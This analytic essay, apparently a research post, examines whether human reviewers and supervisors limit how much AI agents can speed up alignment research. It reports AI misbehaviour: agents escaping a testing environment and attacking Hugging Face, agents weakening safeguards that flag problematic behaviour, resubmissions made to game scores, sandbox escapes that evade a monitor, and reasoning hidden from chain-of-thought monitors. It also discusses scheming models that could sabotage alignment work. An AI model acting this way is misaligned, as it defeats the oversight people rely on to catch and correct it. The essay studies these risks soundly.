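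Organizers have responded by requiring authors to review. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* answers complaints from language processing researchers who had asked for a light reviewing load and received a heavy one. It explains that the request form applied only to volunteers, and that authors had to review regardless. This requirement makes the supply of reviews grow with the number of authors, but it does not help when each author submits more papers, which agents make possible.

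AI is only one cause of the strain on conference review. The field was growing quickly well before agents could run experiments, and NeurIPS more than doubled in size in those years. Conference reviewers are also unpaid, whereas a company that needs more checking can pay for it. The strain at conferences therefore doesn't show how much checking a company could buy.

Some papers appear to have been submitted without even their authors checking them. For *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) ran an automated search for papers stating that their own results were placeholders, then checked each match manually. One ICLR 2027 submission described every value in several of its tables as simulated and still to be replaced with real output. Shah lists 20 ICLR submissions and 10 other papers that contain such statements or blanks marked "TBD". He stresses that this doesn't show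 whether AI wrote the text or whether anyone meant to deceive. He writes that there seem to be more such papers, but he had no time to verify them.

### Automated reviewers

One option is to have AI do the reviewing. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before engineers merge them. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs.

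If an AI reviewer did equally well on research, it would lower the error rate in the earlier example from about 8% of accepted results to about 5%. That is a worthwhile gain, though two thirds of the errors that people miss would remain. Its value would also depend on how many false alarms people had to investigate. These bugs eventually broke something in public, but an error in an alignment paper may never cause a visible incident, so it is harder to measure what fraction of such errors a reviewer catches.

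Authors can also use AI to find mistakes before a human reviewer reads their paper. Google's Paper Assistant Tool reads drafts and sends comments to the authors, and ICLR does not let its reviewers see those comments. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026), a joint announcement by Google and the ICLR organizers, gives results from a trial at ICML 2026. Of the responding authors with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said its feedback led them to run new experiments. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. Still, if even a fifth of drafts contain a serious gap that software can find, reviewers have been spending many hours on problems that could have been caught before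 review.

Giving AI to reviewers has had less visible effect. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, which had more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The organizers let some reviewers use language models in limited ways and barred others from using them. The policy made almost no difference to scores, decisions or the reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, so the two groups differed less than the organizers intended. The unchanged scores may be good news if the models saved reviewers time, but they aren't evidence that AI help made reviewers better at spotting bad papers.

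Fully automated reviewers are inconsistent. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-written reviews of ICLR papers, in which each model reviewed the same papers ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, reproduced its scores exactly for only 56.5% of the papers. Exact agreement is a strict standard, and human reviewers disagree with each other too. But an agent can resubmit its work far more often than a person can, and when the reviewer is inconsistent, each resubmission gives the work another chance to pass.

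The filter in the table lets through 20% of invalid submissions. If an agent may submit each result five times, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, 67% of invalid results get through. With 10% of submissions valid, the gain from filtering falls from 3.3 times to 1.4 times. Independence is the worst case, since a real filter would reject some flaws every time. But Anthropic's automated researchers did resubmit unchanged methods to try for a higher score by chance, so an organization that relies on a filter probably has to limit submissions or keep a record of earlier attempts.

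People also miss errors. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, found more than 50 hallucinated claims in ICLR 2026 submissions that several human reviewers had missed, according to Voss. Software and people seem to miss different errors, which is a good reason to use both.

### Helping people judge

AI can help a person judge work that would otherwise be too difficult or take too long. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. This is meant to make false arguments easier to spot, because a capable opponent can point out the weak step. In decomposition, AI splits a large question into small ones that people or other AI systems can answer separately. An organization can also train a model to imitate the judgments that people reach with this help, then use that model for routine cases.

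Carlsmith considers it an open question how far these methods can go. He doubts that a crowd of untrained online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, however well AI systems debated it in front of them. Alignment researchers judging work at their own level are much better equipped to evaluate it. Unaided models are not yet good judges of such work, as Baig and colleagues found with research proposals.

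Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers they already know. Carlsmith suggests having one AI defend the true answer and another a false one, then seeing whether a judge who knows nothing about the subject picks the true answer. Researchers could also leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data and ask physicists from other fields to recover them with the model's help. In subjects with few agreed answers, such as philosophy, they could plant subtle mistakes in good arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them.

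These experiments are outcome-gradable, so agents could run many of them to search for better forms of debate, much as they searched for better training methods. An organization could thereby turn compute into faster review. If AI help cut the time for a check from eight hours to two without letting more errors through, the same 20 researchers could check 100 results a week instead of 25. Output would still be proportional to the number of reviewers, but each could check four times as many results. The main doubt is whether a method that works on questions with known answers also works on a safety case, where nobody can look up the answer.

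### Checking a process once

Evaluating the process that produces results, rather than every result, could make output less dependent on headcount. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen results from one set of agents and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agents' results are wrong. At eight hours per result, this takes 2,400 hours, or twelve weeks for the 20 researchers. After that, the agents could produce any number of results without further review.

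This works only while the process stays the same. Companies release new models every few months, and the agents may move on to harder problems, where they make different mistakes. Reviewers also have to be able to recognize errors, which is the original difficulty with conceptual work. A scheming AI, meaning one that deliberately pursues power without its developers' knowledge, could do honest work whenever it expected a check. Carlsmith adds that such an AI might withhold good research, which inspecting the results it hands over would not reveal.

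The number of reviewers an organization needs depends on how often its agents cheat. If one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 50%, a thousand runs of each would include about 10 with cheating from the first and 500 from the second. An organization that could afford only the second model would need far more reviewers to be as confident in its results.

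## Supervising agents at work

Supervision happens while an agent is still working, before it hands in a result for verification. It combines directing the agent and watching for mistakes and misconduct. Directing means answering the agent's questions, correcting its misunderstandings and deciding what it should try when its first plan fails. Watching matters because some problems can't be fixed afterward. If an agent starts a training run on the wrong dataset on Friday evening, even a perfect review on Monday can't recover the weekend's compute. If it has deleted shared files or broken into another company's computers, the review comes too late to prevent the harm.

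### How many agents one person can run

Researchers who study how people control several robots at once call the number that one person can handle the fan-out. Suppose an agent runs unattended for a time $T$, then needs somebody for a time $I$, then runs again. One full cycle lasts $T + I$, and the agent takes up the person's attention for only $I$ of it. During the rest of the cycle the person can help other agents, so the fan-out is

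$$F = \frac{T+I}{I} = 1 + \frac{T}{I}$$

If agents run for 60 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 15 minutes, one person can supervise 5 of them. If they run for four hours instead, one person can supervise 17. An organization can supervise $F$ times as many agents as it has full-time supervisors.

If one of the two fifty-person organizations has 250 agents and the other has 5,000, then at a fan-out of 5 each can use exactly 250, and the richer one's other 4,750 sit idle. At a fan-out of 17, the richer one can use 850, 3.4 times as many as its rival. More reliable agents therefore multiply what each person gets done, but an organization that has run out of oversight capacity still has to double its staff to double its output. People would stop being the limit for the richer organization only at a fan-out of 100, which, with 15-minute interventions, would require its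 agents to work alone for about a day at a time.

The formula makes supervision look easier than it is because it assumes that agents ask for help at convenient moments. If the running times and the interventions vary randomly around 60 and 15 minutes, a standard queueing calculation shows that a person with five agents will have, on average, one waiting for help. Switching between projects also takes time. If a supervisor needs five extra minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the fan-out falls from 5 to 4 in the first example and from 17 to 13 in the second.

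A larger problem is that longer runs may need longer interventions, because an agent produces more for its supervisor to read in four hours than in one. If catching up takes an hour instead of 15 minutes, the fan-out falls back to 5. This applies Liang's argument that human effort grows in proportion to the task to a single working day. The fan-out will rise only if agents need help less often and each intervention takes no longer than before.

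Faster agents do not help either if they only reach the next difficulty sooner. An agent that works twice as fast would need attention after 30 minutes instead of 60, so one person could supervise only three. At any moment, two agents would be running at double speed instead of four at normal speed, so the total work would be the same. An organization can use more compute to make its agents faster, but its output per supervisor depends on how much an agent gets done between interventions.

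### What OpenAI has reported about its own researchers

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of how its research staff use agents. They are the most detailed evidence so far on supervision inside an AI company, although neither measures fan-out directly.

The September account gave a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of running time, summed across all agents, for every eight hours a person works. That equals about one agent per person running around the clock. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October. That equals nearly two agents running around the clock.

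Many researchers now run several agents at once. More than two thirds had daily peaks that averaged at least four, which looks close to the fan-out of 5 in the first example. These peaks may overstate how many agents people supervise, because in September OpenAI included subagents, which are agents started by another agent. A researcher who gives one agent a task and never deals with the three subagents it starts would count as running four. If the November figures use the same definition, some researchers with a peak of four were talking to only one agent.

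Agents still needed a good deal of direction. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, and far more was code, technical help and monitoring of training runs. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, though it also had much more compute by then.

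Agents also saved people some work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could improve other systems. A researcher who asks an agent why a job crashed still has to supervise the agent, but no longer takes up a colleague's time.

For the second account, OpenAI changed its method and estimated how often agents finished a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the table. The last column is the average number of tasks a researcher can delegate for each one that fails or needs help, which is $1/(1-p)$ for a success rate of $p$.

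| Delegated work | Period (2026) | Unaided success | Tasks per failure or rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | March | 23% | 1.3 |
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | October | 46% | 1.9 |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | March | 13% | 1.1 |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | October | 35% | 1.5 |
| Monitoring training runs | August to October | 79% | 4.8 |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to October | 25% | 1.3 |

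Success on the shorter tasks doubled, but the share of tasks that might need a person fell only from 77% to 54%. If every such task took the same amount of human time, a researcher could delegate about 1.4 times as many tasks as before. Each percentage point adds much more as success approaches 100%. Going from 90% to 95% would double the number of tasks a researcher could delegate, as would going from 98% to 99%.

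If a project had equally many tasks of the two kinds in the last two rows, 78% of the failures and rescues would come from the code that serves models. Making agents perfect at monitoring training runs would then eliminate less than a quarter of people's interventions. OpenAI similarly expects that, across research as a whole, the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of people's effort and become the important bottlenecks.

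### What researchers said, and what they would give up

In interviews for the November account, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop", careless output that somebody has to read and throw away. OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited these to people. They said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about the initial training of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's overall view that humans are "still central to AI development".

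OpenAI also tracked which research areas its staff worked on. Between January and September, the time they spent on safety and alignment grew by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any area. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, staff who moved from other work, and the aftermath of an attack by its own agents in July. It added people even though it had plenty of agents by then. The tally is only a rough guide to where effort went, and part of the increase may reflect a change in priorities that would have happened without a shortage of human labor.

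A survey asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, this means that both inputs still matter a great deal, and that a 1% cut in compute would hurt a team about 1.4 times as much as a 1% cut in staff. But the question was hypothetical, and because a team's compute also runs its experiments, the answers can't separate the value of more agents from the value of more experiments.

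In October, the median researcher used \$2,400 of AI a day at the prices an outside customer would pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used \$23,000. The range would probably be narrower if everyone ran the same number of agents on the same models. Some heavy users may have run more expensive models, or given their agents automatically scored problems, which need little supervision.

The success rates have several weaknesses as evidence about supervision. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the rates can rise because people have learned which tasks agents are good at. In the September account, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which might well be the ones that needed the most human attention. It also counted managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

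Most importantly, a success rate doesn't measure how long an intervention takes. Typing "yes, continue" and spending two hours correcting a misguided plan both count as help. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic closer to the first. Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. If most interventions become approvals like this one, the fan-out could rise very quickly without any change in the share of tasks that involve an intervention.

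Evidence from outside the AI companies is thinner and mostly concerns chatbots. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. If the same is true of agents, difficult alignment projects would need the most supervision, and it would have to come from the people who are hardest to find, so an organization couldn't meet its need for supervisors by hiring whoever is available.

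### Why watching may get harder

Better agents should need less direction, but they may also become harder to monitor, because much of the monitoring depends on reading their chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself as it works through a problem. An agent's file edits may look ordinary, for example, while its chain of thought shows that they are meant to make a failed experiment look successful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this text a unique opportunity for oversight, but warns that reading it misses some misbehavior and that the opportunity might not last.

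In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported the encouraging finding that models were bad at controlling their reasoning when asked, which made it harder for them to hide anything there. But two months later, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how this and other conditions that oversight depends on might weaken.

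By December, tests of new models showed that the erosion had begun. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests frontier models before release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

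A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch a plan that the model worked out without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests of GPT-6 Astra, says that without writing anything down, the model solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, though doing so over tens of thousands of words is still hard for them. AISI tested models only with such an instruction, so the result doesn't show how often they do this unprompted.

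In a third test, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of trials, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all trials. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring is still useful, but AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

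Some of the causes seem to be ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when initial training has made them better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI acknowledges that these abilities are indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies scale them up.

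The effect on headcount depends on which grows more, the time agents can work alone or the time people need to inspect their work. Suppose a new model can work alone for four hours instead of one, but people no longer trust its written reasoning and need 30 minutes instead of 15 to reconstruct what it did. The fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, would rise from 5 to 9, compared with 17 if inspections still took 15 minutes. The longer inspections would use up at least half of the possible gain, though the organization would still be better off with the new model. It would be worse off if inspection time grew faster than the time between inspections.

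### When safeguards set the pace

An organization that can't watch its agents well enough may decide to stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

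On July 20, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that supplies isolated environments for training. It brought the service back with many more restrictions, and the compute used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Until August 6, most of the reinforcement learning it did on Astra-class models was meant to test the new safety and security measures.

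A second restriction followed on August 7. Early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, so OpenAI allowed work on it only in higher-security environments. In the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been assigned about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

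More chips would not have sped up the Astra work that week, because the safeguards limited it. OpenAI chose this bottleneck, since it could have carried on as before and accepted the risk. Researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, and OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls will naturally shift to other parts of research.

Alignment research might respond to a shortage of supervision in the same way. An organization with many agents and few supervisors could move its compute to older models, more isolated environments or automatically scored problems. The number of experiments it runs might hardly fall. But a team that wants to know how the newest model behaves can't always learn this from an older one, so the work that can be moved may be the less important part. OpenAI's figures also cover only one company for a few weeks, and they measure how it trained models, not how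 agents do research. They are good evidence that compute can be moved to other work, but weak evidence that the other work was equally valuable.

### Handing the watching to AI monitors

One reply is that people don't need to monitor the agents themselves. Companies already have one AI model review the actions and reasoning of another. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a worrying sign can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. AI monitors aren't subject to boredom, and an organization can increase their number in proportion to its agents.

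Suppose agents complete 10,000 sessions a day and a monitor flags 1% of them. If a person needs 15 minutes to investigate each alarm, the 100 alarms take 25 hours, or about a working day for three people. One person can then cover about 3,200 sessions a day. The number of people needed still grows with the number of sessions, unless the monitor raises fewer false alarms, but few organizations would find investigating alarms their tightest limit. Directing agents would limit them much sooner, at 5 or 17 agents per person.

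This calculation assumes that the monitor catches serious misconduct. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 sessions involve serious misconduct and the monitor misses one. People reading unflagged sessions at random would have to read about 10,000 to find a single miss. It takes far less work to plant examples of known misconduct and count how many the monitor catches. As with spot checks of finished results, if the monitor catches all of 300 planted examples, it probably misses fewer than 1% of cases like them.

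A test of this kind takes the same effort whether the organization runs ten agents or ten million, so it weakens the link between output and headcount. But it has to be repeated for every new model, with examples that resemble what that model would do. AISI's results are a reason for doubt, because a monitor that did well against last year's agents may do badly against this year's. AI can help write the examples, but someone then has to judge whether one AI system can reliably predict the misconduct of another, possibly a copy of itself.

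Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October, two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. As long as this happens, people have reason to keep control of the monitors' code and settings, decide which systems an agent may reach, and approve any action that would be hard to undo.

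Only some of these duties grow with the amount of agent work. Alarms and approvals do, so an organization that runs more agents needs more people to handle them, or better monitors. Setting permissions for a type of agent takes about as long for a thousand copies as for one. However many agents are running, a handful of managers can decide to pause some of the work, as OpenAI did with part of its training in July.

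## How fast the human-only share is shrinking

If the human-only share falls from a half to a fiftieth, Amdahl's limit on the gain from agents rises from two times to fifty times. How long headcount stays important therefore depends on how quickly the share falls. AI companies began publishing measurements of the share in 2026, but these cover AI model development in general and are only a rough guide to alignment research.

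### What Anthropic measured

Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright made the most direct attempt to measure the human-only share in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). They drew about 15,000 tasks from the company's July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did the work in each category, and a separate Claude model rated each category from 0 to 5 on Epoch AI's automation scale. Tadepalli explains that each category was weighted by the staff time spent on it.

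By August, AI led about 26% of the work under human supervision (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work (level 3 or higher), but none was fully automated (level 5), according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements.

The human-only share implied by these ratings depends on what counts as automated. If only AI-led work counts, the share is 74%, and agents could raise output per person by about a third at most. If collaboration counts too, the share is below 10%, and the limit is more than ten times the original output. The actual share depends on how many hours people still spend on tasks at each level. If AI-led tasks take 10% of the human time they once took, collaborative tasks 40% and the rest 90%, the same work would take about 37% of the original human time, and each person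 could get 2.7 times as much done.

Because the 26% is weighted by current staff time, tasks that AI handles almost alone count for little in it. If AI-led tasks take a tenth of the human time they used to and all other tasks take half, the 26% corresponds to about 64% of the work as it was before AI, which is the share to use in Amdahl's formula.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how fast people's work disappeared. Many categories could have moved from just below level 4 to just above it with little change in how people worked. Claude was also rating its own contribution, and outsiders can't check the individual ratings because Anthropic published only the totals.

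### Eight times the code, but not eight times the progress

Estimates of how much AI has raised output differ widely. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024, when the amount stayed flat. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

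The models themselves have improved less dramatically. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving them on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's own August estimate, in a private version of its risk report, was just below two times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

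Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), a news article on the company's findings, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so the company's own view may not be settled.

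A human bottleneck can explain how AI could write most of the code without speeding up model development much. Suppose a code change used to take ten hours, four to write it and six to specify, review and test it. If AI does the writing but its unfamiliar code takes an extra hour to review, the change still takes seven hours, and an engineer finishes 1.4 times as many. If such changes are 30% of the work of improving a model, the whole process speeds up by only about 10%, which would be hard to see in benchmark scores.

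Anthropic's figures put output at four times its earlier level and code at eight times, so each result now uses twice as much code, probably because code has become easier to produce. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such work is useful, but nobody would have spent four years on it, and it may do little to improve the next model.

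Compute could account for much of the remaining gap. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Experiments take chips and time no matter how quickly people design them. Ideas may also be getting harder to find, in which case a company needs more research effort each year to maintain its pace. Google DeepMind's progress could then stay steady even with a lot of help from AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic also depends on the benchmark comparison, falling to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

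Slow progress despite fast coding is weak evidence of a large human-only share, because a shortage of chips would have much the same effect. Hiring would not relieve that shortage. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the gain currently comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

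### Estimating the decline from the length of tasks

Tadepalli estimates the speed of the decline without relying on companies' self-reports. Tadepalli measures the difficulty of each research task only by the time a skilled person needs for it, and assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. That length is the model's time horizon, which METR measures as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The human-only share is the share of all research hours in tasks longer than the horizon.

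To turn a longer horizon into a smaller share, Tadepalli needs to know how research hours are spread over long tasks. The assumption is a Pareto tail, a pattern in which long tasks become rarer at a steady proportional rate:

$$1-\alpha = B\left(\frac{\tau}{\tau_0}\right)^{-k}$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the human-only share, $\tau$ is the time horizon, $\tau_0$ is the task length at which the tail begins, and $B$ is the share of hours in tasks longer than $\tau_0$. The exponent $k$ measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli starts the tail at four hours and estimates $k$ at 1.31 from tasks that METR had paid people to complete. Each doubling of the time horizon then reduces the human-only share to $2^{-1.31}$, or about 40%, of its previous value.

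In METR's data, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours. The table starts at four hours and follows three doublings of that length. The range comes from the highest and lowest values of $k$ that Tadepalli considers, 1.87 and 0.52. The last column is Amdahl's limit.

| Time horizon | Human-only share | Range | Largest possible gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 74% | – | 1.4 times |
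| 8 hours | 30% | 20–52% | 3.4 times |
| 16 hours | 12% | 6–36% | 8.3 times |
| 32 hours | 5% | 1.5–25% | 21 times |

Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, so three doublings take roughly 13 months. In the calibration, better algorithms account for 46% of that growth and more training compute accounts for the rest. If compute stopped growing, the same three doublings would take more than two years.

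Whether people remain the limit also depends on how fast AI labor grows. A falling human-only share raises the ceiling that people impose on research, but an organization needs more AI labor to get near it. With compute and headcount fixed, the ceiling rises faster than AI labor in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. In those cases, the headcount elasticity eventually falls towards zero, and output follows AI labor. In the other 20%, people become the limit and the elasticity rises towards one.

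Tadepalli uses only the slope of the curve, which is easier to defend than its level. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Based on the table, that would have left people with about 12% of the work in spring 2026. Yet in August, Anthropic rated only a quarter of its work as led by AI and none of it as fully autonomous. A model that completes a well-defined task half of the time can help a great deal, but someone still has to check which attempts succeeded.

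### Does alignment research fit on that scale?

The estimate of $k$ depends on very few long tasks. Only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its collection take eight hours or more, but it has measured times for only five of them. A sample missing its longest tasks makes long work look rarer than it is, so the human-only share may be falling more slowly than the baseline suggests. When Tadepalli fits the tail from one hour upward instead of four, $k$ drops to 0.52, and a doubling removes only 30% of the remaining work. In the data themselves, going from four hours to eight halves the share, from 74% to 37%.

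Taken literally, the baseline curve also implies that tasks of more than 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, make up only 0.6% of research. This could be true if research breaks down into short, separate pieces, but it is much harder to believe if spending several months working out what a vague worry about AI means counts as a single task.

The content of the tasks is a more serious problem for applying the horizon to alignment research. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They have a clear scope and need little outside context, and nearly all can be graded by outcome. METR scored them on sixteen kinds of "messiness" found in real work. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The horizon is therefore most informative about work like the experiments in which Anthropic's agents searched for better training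 methods after people had chosen the metric.

The time a judgment takes is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Two senior researchers might decide in an afternoon that a promising line of work rests on a bad definition. On Tadepalli's scale that is a four-hour task, a length AI mastered long ago. The human decisions in Anthropic's next-step test took far less than an afternoon, but the models' proposals seldom beat them when the researcher had chosen well. Such judgments are hard because they require experience and lack quick feedback, and neither is reflected in the time they take. Conversely, formalizing a long proof could take people years, but AI can do it because a program checks every step.

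One could keep the calibration for most research and add a part that doesn't shrink. Let $m$ be the share of work in judgments that a longer horizon does not help with. If the human-only share starts at 74%, then after $n$ doublings it is

$$m + (0.74-m)\times 0.40^n$$

With $m$ at 5%, people still do 9.5% of the work after three doublings instead of 4.9%, and 5.3% after six instead of 0.3%. Amdahl's limit would be a gain of about 19 times if people do 5.3% of the work, and more than 300 times if they do 0.3%. Nobody has measured $m$ for alignment. The recent progress in choosing experiments suggests that at least some of it will shrink, but METR can't estimate how much from software tasks, even by collecting more data on them.

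### Is AI's help speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if companies added no people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly calculate that, for progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Going by how much engineers say AI speeds them up, the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

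With a gain of ten points, a return of 9% a point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while 15% makes it four times as productive. If engineers overestimate their gains, as Anthropic suspects its staff do, the true return was even lower. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

This seems more cautious than Tadepalli's result, in which the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration hold in 49% of simulations, but the two calculations cover different periods. Cunningham and colleagues describe the recent past, when people were still involved in nearly every step, while Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if present trends continue. A smaller human-only share could raise the 9%, since a better model adds little while its work waits for a person, but a shortage of compute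 or data could still keep the return low. Neither calculation measures alignment research, and even a self-sustaining acceleration might mostly speed up tasks with clear scores.

### Decisions that people may want to keep

Both calibrations are about what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people might stay in research jobs even after AI could do the work equally well at the same cost, because of regulation or slow adoption. In alignment, people might also stay because the research is meant to establish whether AI systems can be trusted, and giving those systems the final judgment would assume that they can be.

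If an AI system with flawed values runs the safety tests on its successor, interprets them and recommends release, it might overlook the same flaws in the new model or deliberately hide them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or corrupt the training of future systems. Anthropic worries that the rare misconduct of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

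The risk of hidden flaws compounds across model generations. If each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a hidden flaw that it passes on to all later ones, the chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations is 40%. If people catch four out of five of these flaws before release, the chance falls to about 10%. With models arriving every few months, ten generations might take only a few years.

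Greater capability doesn't remove this reason for human involvement. A stronger model might assess a safety case better than any person could, but it would also be better at getting a false one accepted. To justify handing over the decision, people would need independent evidence about the model's aims, for example from tools that reliably read them from its internal activity. Until such evidence exists, this part of the human-only share could stay the same size while the rest shrinks.

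The argument holds only if the human check works. A manager who approves a 300-page safety report without being able to follow it only delays the release. AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor suggests that some checks will lose their value unless people get better tools. It would make sense to keep people where they can still catch problems, and at the few decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as what a new model is trained to value or whether to release it.

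Steps of this kind may take very little labor. At Anthropic, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a human reviewer, IT之家 reports. If each took two hours to review, three people could read them all. The number doesn't have to grow with the number of agents, because the company decides how many transcripts to pass on. But if it ran ten times as many agents and still passed on 50, people would probably see one flagged transcript in 20,000 instead of one in 2,000, so the human step would remain but could offer less protection.

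Competition gives companies a reason to go further and drop such steps, and the reason gets stronger as AI improves. If a human sign-off makes up 5% of the original work and agents do everything else ten times as fast as people, keeping the sign-off lowers the overall speed-up from 10 to 6.9. When agents are a hundred times as fast, it lowers the speed-up from 100 to 17, even though the sign-off takes no longer than before. A rival that skips it could pull far ahead in a few months.

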